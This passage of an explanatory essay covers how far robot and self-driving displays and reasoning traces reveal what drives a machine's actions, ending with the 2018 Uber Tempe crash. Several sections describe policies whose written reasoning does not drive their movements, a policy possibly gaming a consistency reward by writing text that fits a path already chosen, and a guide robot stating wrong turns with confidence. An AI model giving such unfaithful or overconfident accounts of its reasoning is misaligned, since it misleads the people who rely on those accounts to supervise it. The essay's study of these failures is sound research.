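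The displays may help more than these figures suggest. With so few drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Lighting and the visibility of the hazard mattered far more. The odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first. According to the paper's discussion, drivers felt more aware at night, but its results show lower ratings for both awareness and trust.

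A missing box is also hard to notice. The driver first has to spot the pedestrian, and by then may already know enough to brake. They can then infer from the missing box that they shouldn't wait for the car to do it. While the pedestrian is still behind a parked car, the lack of a box doesn't yet indicate a failure. All the drivers had practised with one silent failure and knew what to look for, whereas drivers on an ordinary commute don't expect one.

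### A car that names what it is reacting to

A driver who already knows a car's weaknesses has less to work out in an emergency. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional built a system called CW-Net that can help drivers learn these weaknesses. It turns activity inside the neural network that plans the car's movements into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and shows them to the driver. The last stage of the network can use only these concepts to choose a movement, so the display shows what the choice was based on.

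On a private track, the explanations helped safety drivers, who sit at the wheel of a test car in case it fails, predict the car's behaviour more accurately. A larger simulation with non-experts gave similar results (Zewe, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, 2026). The simulation used situations recorded on Las Vegas streets (Infobae, *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento*, 2026).

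In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the researchers behind CW-Net, describes a test in which a car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed that the car was stopping for the cone, but it still stopped after the researchers took the cone away. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

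In the other case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver thought this was because it had recognised the cyclist. In fact, a backup safety system was applying the brakes, and the display showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. Accounts differ on whether anything in the car had recognised the cyclist. Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist properly but the planner didn't use the detection, while Infobae reports that the planning model wasn't well set up to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have hit this one. The driver became more careful around cyclists, which was justified on either account.

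A performance record would not have revealed this problem, because every stop would have counted as a success. CW-Net's display covered the planner but not the backup system, so the driver could tell that the planner wasn't responding to the cyclist, but the researchers needed further analysis to find out what was stopping the car.

Motional used an early, experimental planner with known gaps, so there were more mistakes for the display to reveal than there would have been with a better planner, but the results are still encouraging. The main difference from the silent-failure experiment may be when people can use the information. The safety drivers saw the same car make the same mistake repeatedly, so they could learn about it and change how they approached the next cyclist. The drivers in the simulator had to notice each failure and respond within about ten seconds.

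### Telling people what to correct

People also supervise robots by teaching them, usually with more time to think. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at various distances. The robot later keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop, because it can't tell from the demonstrations that the laptop matters.

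Their model of a demonstration explains why:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the demonstrated movement and $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures one feature of it, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. If $\beta_i$ is zero for the laptop, the laptop's term is zero whatever $\theta_i$ is, so the demonstrations are equally likely from someone who doesn't care about the laptop and someone who cares a great deal but was paying attention to the cup.

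The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose the cup never tilts by more than three degrees, but passes the laptop at 10, 50 and 25 centimetres. The robot compares each feature's spread with the spread in simulated demonstrations where that feature was a goal and in others where it wasn't. It then picks the features that the person most probably neglected and tells them, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop. The message asks them to keep the laptop in mind and demonstrate again, without assuming that they care about it.

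Merker and colleagues tested this on 12 people with a real robot arm. Everyone knew the four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each participant tried three versions of the robot. One only asked for more demonstrations. Another first performed the task as it had learned it so far, so people could watch for the mistake. The third named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers then retrained the robot on the new demonstrations and measured how well the movements it preferred met all four goals.

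| What people received before demonstrating | Change in how well the robot met the goals |
|---|---|
| A request for more demonstrations | −0.018 |
| A performance of what the robot had learned | −0.016 |
| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The named feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). The gain was only about 2 per cent of the range between the worst and best movements, but the other two versions made the robot slightly worse. Watching the robot was no more helpful than having no information (p = 0.966). So seeing a robot go wrong may not be enough to show people what to fix, even when they know exactly what it is supposed to do.

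Part of the gain probably came from the software rather than the people. After naming a feature, the software gave it more weight in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had now attended to it. That assumption wasn't justified in the other conditions. The robot's statement was also always correct, because the researchers had chosen the neglected feature themselves. A robot that named the wrong feature would waste people's effort and might learn something false.

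### What ratings leave out

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied a robot whose explanations were sometimes wrong, but measured only how people felt about it. The four-legged robot led people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians, while a language model described the way ahead in at most eight words at a time. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

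In one version, the robot mentioned only obstacles. In a second, it also described its planned route. The robot spoke every three seconds in both. In a third version, it gave both kinds of information but drew on more camera images and spoke every two seconds. After each walk, participants rated the explanations and their trust in the robot from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with the second version, which averaged 3.74, compared with 3.30 for the first and 3.26 for the third. Only the difference between the second and third versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was also higher for the second version than for the third (3.81 and 3.49), but that difference wasn't significant after correction.

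Satisfaction and trust were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.949), and Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But people answered both sets of questions on the same form, right after the same walk, and someone who enjoyed the walk would probably rate both highly. A correlation this high may just mean that both sets measured much the same feeling.

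On the walks, some participants had minor collisions with walls and support beams, which the robot's detector couldn't recognise. In the two versions that described the route, the robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there. Yet both blind or visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot because it spoke so definitely, and one added that it wasn't guessing. The language model's instructions included a word limit but nothing about expressing doubt, so its confident tone was no guide to accuracy. Someone who hears "clear path ahead" has no reason to check for a beam the detector missed.

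A fairer test would have been to stop the robot before each junction and ask people which way it was about to turn, or to compare the number of collisions between versions. The participants' comments suggest that the explanations might have helped them predict its turns, since several found that hearing about an obstacle and then the robot's planned response prepared them for its next movement. The ratings don't measure how often the robot made the movement they expected.

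In an earlier army experiment, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) measured both trust and knowledge in 45 students who monitored a simulated robot vehicle accompanying a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status. A second group also saw its reasoning, and a third saw its status, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw the reasoning without the predictions. The three groups didn't differ significantly on factual questions about what the robot was doing.

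Boyce and colleagues write that their research demonstrates the potential of such displays to improve both trust and situation awareness. Their results support the claim about trust but not the one about awareness, although with groups this small, the study could have missed a modest gain in awareness. If they had used only the trust questionnaires, the middle display would have looked like a clear success.

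People can also underrate what they have learned. Those who watched the R5 robot on video learned more from its display than they reported. So researchers can't correct the ratings by assuming that people always overrate their learning. They have to ask a question that has a right answer or give people a mistake to catch.

### Information that changes a decision

Designers could decide what to show by asking what the supervisor would do differently after reading it. RoboLeader's reason for a detour meets this standard because an operator who knows that the fog has cleared can reject the detour. The time of the fog report meets it only if the operator also knows what to conclude from an old report. A teacher who sees the name of a neglected feature knows what to demonstrate next, and a driver who sees on a display that the car is ignoring a cyclist knows to slow down early.

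The supervisor also needs time to use the information, so displays are better suited to deciding on a robot's proposals, teaching it, and learning its weaknesses before they matter. The case for displays is weakest when someone has to notice a silent failure and respond within seconds. In that situation, letting drivers practise with the car's typical failures beforehand seems safer than relying on them to spot a missing box, though none of these experiments compared the two.

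## Whether a robot's stated reasoning drives its actions

A driver who slows down because a display shows that the car is ignoring a cyclist is relying on the display to be accurate about the car. CW-Net's display was accurate about the planner because the last stage of the planner's network could use only the concepts on the screen. Many newer robots provide an account that is less closely tied to their planning. Their networks generate a short text about the scene and the plan, called a reasoning trace, and then produce the movement.

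Suppose the home robot writes "The mug on the counter is blue. There is no green mug here. Go to the living room" and then leaves the kitchen. The user can understand this reasoning, and it matches what the robot does. But the network also received the camera images when it chose the movement. The robot may have left for some other reason, and might have left even if it had written something else.

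### How a policy learns to write before it moves

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out the intermediate steps. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this to a robot arm by training OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, to write out its reasoning before moving the arm.

Their traces always have the same parts. For "put the carrot in the red bowl", the policy restates the task and lists the planned steps. It then picks the current step, gives a reason (the gripper already holds the carrot, so the next step is to go to the bowl), and names a small movement such as "move right". The trace ends with the gripper's position in the camera image and a labelled box around each object. A full trace takes about 350 tokens, compared with 7 for the movement alone, so the policy is slow unless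 it reuses parts of a trace for several movements.

The training examples came from 60,000 recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. The recordings contained no reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues used other software to add them. One model described the scene, a detector located the objects, and a script turned the arm's recorded motion into phrases such as "move left". Google's language model Gemini then wrote a plan that fitted the instruction and the motion, with a short reason for each step.

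In these examples, the movement came first, and a system that had no part in it wrote the reason afterwards. The policy learns to write the reason first and then move. It might learn to act on the reason it writes, or it might learn to write a plausible reason while choosing its movement from the images. Either would imitate the examples well.

Writing traces raised the arm's success rate from 44 to 66 per cent with a familiar camera view and from 30 to 64 per cent with an unfamiliar one. Zawalski and colleagues also say that a person can read and correct the traces. When the arm failed to pick up a screwdriver, the trace showed that the policy had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. The researchers caution that reading traces isn't a "bullet-proof" method, since a policy can write one plan and carry out another, but they found that the written plan and the actions often matched.

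A test of human correction used tasks on which the policy succeeded only 32 per cent of the time. A person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning trace to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the new version for the next five steps. The success rate rose by 48 percentage points. Two policies that write no traces received similar remarks as part of their instructions and gained less.

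In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), Trinh, Azam and colleagues gave the robot policy DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong objects, along with the reasoning traces it would have generated for the correct instructions. These traces recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, but the robot still performed 38 points below normal.

So the words in a trace can move a robot. It doesn't follow that the words a policy writes for itself usually do.

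Companies have taken up the idea anyway. The Astribot Team's *Mind to Hand* (2025) describes Lumo-1, a policy for a two-armed mobile robot that reasons before it acts. The last stage of training uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy practises and receives scores, to make the movements match the reasoning. For driving, the chipmaker NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, which pairs a large reasoning network with a much smaller one for movement and produces a reasoning trace with each planned path. On its developer page, NVIDIA says the traces of an earlier Alpamayo model explain "why a vehicle makes specific decisions". In a December post, NVIDIA (2026) extends the Alpamayo approach to robot navigation.

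### Useful reasoning and true reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a robot's reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the policy's decisions, and faithful if it reflects how the policy actually selects its action. Robotics companies have an obvious interest in functional reasoning, but someone who reads a reasoning trace to find out why the robot left the kitchen needs it to be faithful.

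Training on reasoning traces can help a policy even if it writes no trace when it acts. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained policies on examples with traces, left the trace out of some examples, and then had the policies act without writing anything. On 90 simulated tasks, such a policy succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, much the same as one that wrote a trace before every movement. Learning to name and locate an object such as a carrot had apparently taught the network to pick it out of an image, and the network kept that skill when it no longer wrote traces.

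On a real arm with more varied tasks, writing the trace still helped. Without it, the policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the network could memorise the reasoning. They also had a policy produce meaningless filler to test whether it merely needed more computing time. That policy did slightly worse than one that produced no text. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, but much of its benefit comes during training.

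Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found something similar in driving. Removing the reasoning traces lowered their models' planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a great deal. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training that plays no part in planning, but their evidence doesn't establish this. As Manalu, Wazir and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), comparing models trained with and without traces can't show whether a particular model's path depends on the text it has just generated. Testing that requires changing the text and checking whether the path changes.

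### Changing the words

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by such a change. Their policies go through a fixed series of stages: an observation $o$, a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$, a decision $z_3$ and a movement $a$. If an experimenter overwrites the decision with a different one, $z_3'$, a faithful policy satisfies

$$p(a \mid do(z_3 = z_3'),\, o,\, z_1,\, z_2) = p(a \mid z_3')$$

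The left side is the probability of each movement after the experimenter overwrites the decision. The right side contains only the new decision, so nothing else may affect the movement. If the car was going to stay in its lane and the experimenter writes "turn right", the car should turn right, even though the images and the earlier text favoured staying in the lane. Overwriting an earlier stage should likewise change everything after it.

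Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for any car, because the words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is, and a car steered by them alone would soon hit it. It is more reasonable to require that the path change in the way the new words describe.

Manalu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four driving models. They left the images alone, edited the trace and measured how far the planned path moved. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" into a nudge to the right around a truck on the left. Any edit might disturb the path a little, even one that keeps the meaning, so they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused:

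$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. For comparison, the path's shift was also measured with the cameras blanked. The table gives average shifts in metres, with the paraphrase effect subtracted in the first three columns.

| Model and test scenes | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
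|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. In ORION, changing the decision stated in the text has no measurable effect on the path. By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's path shifts when the decision in its trace is changed, but not when the trace is deleted. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture but lacks Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning, responds clearly to only one of the two altered decisions in the table. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened the trace's influence on the path.

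Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and action is weak, because even the largest effect of changing a trace's meaning is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the same model's cameras. That comparison seems harsh, since a car that suddenly loses its cameras ought to change its plans drastically. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's planned path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of many lanes. A bigger problem is that these figures measure how far the path moved but not in which direction, so a two-metre move the wrong way would count as much as one that matched the new text.

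### When the words and the movement merely agree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the path went to the side named in the trace when the traces were unedited. AutoVLA's path matched the trace in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of roads and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

The comparison may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because their traces include small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of its original heading. Even so, a passenger who reads "left" in one of these traces learns almost nothing about which side the car will end up on.

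AutoVLA's stated reasoning nearly always agrees with its path, yet rewriting the reasoning barely changes the path. Something else probably produces both. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as well as images, so if the instruction calls for a left turn, the network can write "left" and steer left without either causing the other.

This is why Foutter and colleagues treat agreement as a weaker test than changing the words. Agreement is far easier to check, though, because it requires only the trace, the images and the path. Their version compares five pairs of stages:

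$$\mathcal{F} = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

Each $R$ is 1 if the later stage fits the earlier one and 0 if it doesn't, so a single mismatch makes the product zero. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. The description should mention the tree and the clear lane beside it, the justification should be that the car must go around the tree, the decision should be a lane change, and the path should cross into the other lane. The fifth pair compares the path directly with the justification, to catch a car that changes lanes without avoiding the tree.

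Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy would always pass, given a perfect judge. An unfaithful policy can also pass. For example, the home robot might have learned to leave any room after scanning it for 20 seconds, because people in its training examples usually gave up by then. In a kitchen with no green mug, it would write that there is no green mug and go to the living room. Every pair would agree, even though the robot left because 20 seconds had passed. If an experimenter changed the trace to "The green mug is by the sink", the robot would still leave.

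The proof also depends on what counts as a match between the observation and the description. Suppose a robot mistakes the green mug for a blue one, writes "blue mug", and leaves because of what it wrote. Its account correctly gives its reason for leaving, but a judge who looks at the image will mark the description as wrong. The trace in which a hammer appeared as a screwdriver would fail for the same reason, though it was the most useful trace that Zawalski and colleagues reported. Comparing the observation with the description tests whether the robot's picture of the scene is accurate. That matters a great deal for safety, but an operator looking for the robot's mistakes needs traces that reveal them.

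### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues examined whether a policy's reasoning improves along with its driving, using 200 driving samples and two versions of an Alpamayo model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. For each sample, an annotator looked at the image and both versions' reasoning traces, and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to a human driver's.

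The later version steered better most reliably when its reasoning was also better. But it often steered better when neither version's reasoning trace fitted the scene, and sometimes when the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. When the two traces were similar, its speed control improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene. Some of these groups must have been small, because there were only 200 samples in total. The result does show that good driving is poor evidence of good reasoning, but it can't show that the text had no effect on the driving, because the annotator compared the text with the scene and not with the car's path.

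*CausalDriveBench* provides similar evidence. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting by the crossing would matter only if they stepped out, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The models' scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their planned paths (r = −0.1), though with only 13 models a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

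#### Training for consistency

If consistency doesn't come with better driving, developers can reward it directly. Foutter and colleagues trained a small model called Pinocchio to classify each of the five pairs as consistent or inconsistent. It was trained on labels from Gemini, which matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a driving policy on about 100,000 scenes in the United States, penalising it for straying from the human driver's path and for every pair that Pinocchio classified as inconsistent. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

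| What the training rewarded | Path error (m) | Description fits scene | Decision fits justification | Path fits decision | All five pairs fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 48.0% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 51.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Match with reference reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 69.2% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

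Even without any reward for consistency, the network's decision almost always followed from its justification. The problems arose when it turned images into words and when it turned the decision into a path. A reader who checks only whether a trace makes sense can therefore miss these errors.

Pinocchio improved both ends and raised the share of fully consistent traces by 18 percentage points compared with training for an accurate path, but its path error was about 4 per cent larger. Some of this gain may only reflect a closer match to how Gemini labels traces, because Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and judged the final results. A policy could also earn the reward by learning to write text that fits a path it has already chosen from the images. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even a fully consistent policy may bypass its own reasoning.

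They also tested whether the training helped in emergencies, using Gemini to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to images of 66 ordinary scenes. Their policy both recognised the hazard in its text and chose a path that responded to it in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three. Every model did badly, perhaps partly because none had trained on artificial images.

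### Holding the movement to the plan

A robot can also write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm that writes that it will pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the plans were right every time even with the smallest training set, and most failures came from the movements.

Their remedy checks the network's movements before the robot makes them, without changing the network. For each step of the plan, the policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts how each would end. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, then receives pictures of the starting scene and the predicted result, along with the step in words, and judges whether the result fulfils the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. In the soup example, this check would reject a sequence that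 ends with the cream cheese in the gripper.

With the check, the arm succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, its success rate was up to 15 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, its success rate was more than 17 points higher than with the next-best method, but it still failed more than half the time.

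The check makes the plan affect what the robot does, even if the network would have ignored the plan. If someone changes "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o will approve different movements. The reasons given for the plan gain no such influence and could still be made up. If the home robot plans to leave the kitchen because it has found no green mug, the check confirms that it leaves but doesn't test the claim about the mug.

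Wu and colleagues have so far tested the method only in simulation, where predicting the result of a movement is easy because the robot's environment is itself the simulator. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and mistakes in either would cause the check to accept bad movements. GPT-4o also makes errors, particularly when something hides the gripper. If all ten proposals are wrong, the check cannot select a good one.

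### Accounts from outside the controller

Some robots' stated reasoning comes from a part of the system that doesn't control their actions. Manalu and colleagues had to exclude the driving model OmniDrive from their experiment because its planner doesn't take its written reasoning as an input, so editing that text can't affect how the car drives. A passenger couldn't tell this from the text, which might be fluent and accurately describe the relevant pedestrian.

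The model that writes the reasoning trace may not run in the car. When NVIDIA launched Alpamayo in January 2026, IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reported that the models would be used to train smaller ones instead of running in vehicles directly. Developers could also use the large models to label and evaluate recorded drives. If a large model reviews a recording and writes that the car slowed for a cyclist, that is its own interpretation, and the smaller model that was driving may have slowed for something else. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about reasoning models that fit on a car's own computers, so in future the same network could both write the trace and drive.

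When a language model explains a robot's behaviour afterwards, it can find a reason that fits, but usually several reasons would. Gemini was in the same position when it added reasons to recordings of people steering a robot arm. A model given only a video has to guess, whereas one given the robot's records can report what they contain. Engineers can then check its sentences against those records, as they could with the guide robot's planner or MIND's list of active features. Even so, MIND's notes often gave the wrong diagnosis.

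Displays can also fail to show what drives a robot's actions. The R5 robot's display came directly from the software that chose its actions, but CW-Net's display left out the backup system that was stopping Motional's car for a cyclist. A vehicle's screen could also show a pedestrian that one component has detected, even though the component that steers doesn't use that detection. An engineer could test for this by deleting the pedestrian from the data that feeds the screen and checking whether the planned path changes.

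### What a reader can rely on

How well a trace predicts a robot's next action depends on how reliably that model does what it writes. AutoVLA is very reliable for left and right, but a model can be that reliable even if the words have no influence on its actions. A passenger who only wants to know which way the car will turn therefore doesn't need a faithful trace, but someone who wants to know what the car would do if the cyclist weren't there does, because a trace that doesn't influence the driving can't show how the car would act in a different situation.

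Traces are less reliable as a list of what the robot has noticed. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a trace had mentioned, the new trace never treated it as still there, so the text does depend on the images. But in the test with painted hazards, even the best model's reasoning responded to the hazard less than a fifth of the time. If a trace leaves out a pedestrian, the network may have missed them altogether, or may still have taken them into account when choosing its path.

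The evidence for traces is strongest when people use them to correct a robot, at least for robot arms, and a correction also gives the user a rough test of the trace. The user in the kitchen can change "blue" to "green" in the robot's text. If the robot then picks up the mug, the label probably helped keep it from doing so before. If it still drives off to the living room, the user should look for the cause outside the text. This test is harmless with a mug, but for a car in traffic, engineers would have to run it on recorded scenes.

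## When a robot departs from what its designers intended

Investigators also have to work from recorded scenes after an accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the official findings, and its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software tracked her. The two documents show how the car represented its surroundings in the last six seconds before the crash, which nobody at the scene could have known.

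### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on that label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

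Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, even though a single position can't show which way something is moving. Someone crossing a road is a little further across each time the sensors detect them, but the software can detect that movement only by comparing the new position with earlier ones.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. From then on, the labels came from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

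| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
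| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path, and the car continued at about 44 mph. The software then planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was too far across for the car to pass on that side, and the software detected an emergency.

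Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no alert when that second began. If permitted braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

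In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### A car that followed its design

The software reported no faults during the trip. Its picture of the road was badly wrong, but it acted on that picture much as Uber had designed it to. A monitor that compared the car's behaviour with its specification would probably have found no discrepancy.

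The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still extrapolate such a person's path from their speed, but only while it labelled them a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label. The NTSB attributes both the missing label and the wrong predictions to the lack of a crosswalk. This explains the wrong predictions, but it is less clear why it would stop the software from recognising a pedestrian.

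The software ignored her earlier positions, which made things worse but can't be the whole explanation. The record shows no change of label between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had a full second to detect that the "bicycle" was moving sideways. It still predicted that the "bicycle" would follow the lane. It seems to have given more weight to its assumption about how bicycles move than to the evidence of where this one was going.

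People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, but it did not apply what it knew about them to the software's list of goals.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software, which kept earlier positions and allowed for jaywalking. This version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking in time to avoid her. The result is good evidence that the changes fix this case, but weaker evidence about the next unusual case, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

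The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph, mainly because it limited how quickly braking could build up. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

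The car also had a collision-avoidance system from its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber's software switched this system off whenever the software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

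### What a better display could have changed

A tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement along it. She could use it to note unusual events, but the investigators don't describe it as showing what the car had detected. She couldn't have known that the car had labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

The operator probably wouldn't have seen a better display either. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. An attentive operator wouldn't have needed a display, because the street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimates that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to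 respond.

An audible alert can get the attention of an operator who is looking elsewhere. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that it was about to hand back control, and she took control three seconds later. But an alert when the software recognised the emergency would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even with full braking. According to the simulation, Volvo's system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact. A useful warning therefore required the software to recognise the danger sooner, which only a design change could achieve.

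One possible exception is an alert triggered when an object's label keeps changing. By 3.8 seconds before impact, the software had already reclassified the same object several times, and it could have reported this without identifying the object. But if labels change often on ordinary streets, operators would soon learn to ignore the alert.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second person in each test car followed its path on a laptop and noted anything unexpected. That person could study a detailed display while the driver watched the road. Uber gave both jobs to the driver after it introduced the tablet, partly so that it could run more cars. After the crash, it went back to two people and added a camera that sends an alert when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera addresses the driver's inattention more directly than a better display would, although it gives the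 operator no information about the car's picture of the road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. This ranking makes sense for the last few seconds, when only the operator could have prevented the crash, but Uber's designers had many more chances to prevent it over the preceding months. The investigators cite research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails, so a design that relies on the operator to catch its mistakes becomes riskier as it makes fewer of them.

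### How designers find such gaps

Designers have more time than operators, so they can use much more detailed displays. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, proposed a live diagram of a robot's plan in which each part blinks as the software uses it. A developer who saw an unexpected part blink could trace the steps back to the sensor reading that triggered it, much as programmers already step through ordinary software.

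A developer with such a diagram could find the leftover testing rule that makes the home robot remove a green mug near the counter's edge from its object list, because the diagram would show the rule becoming active just as the mug disappeared. Theodorou and colleagues expect developers to need raw sensor readings as well. Their paper is a proposal and includes no experiment. Their later test with the robot R5 involved members of the public, not developers looking for faults.

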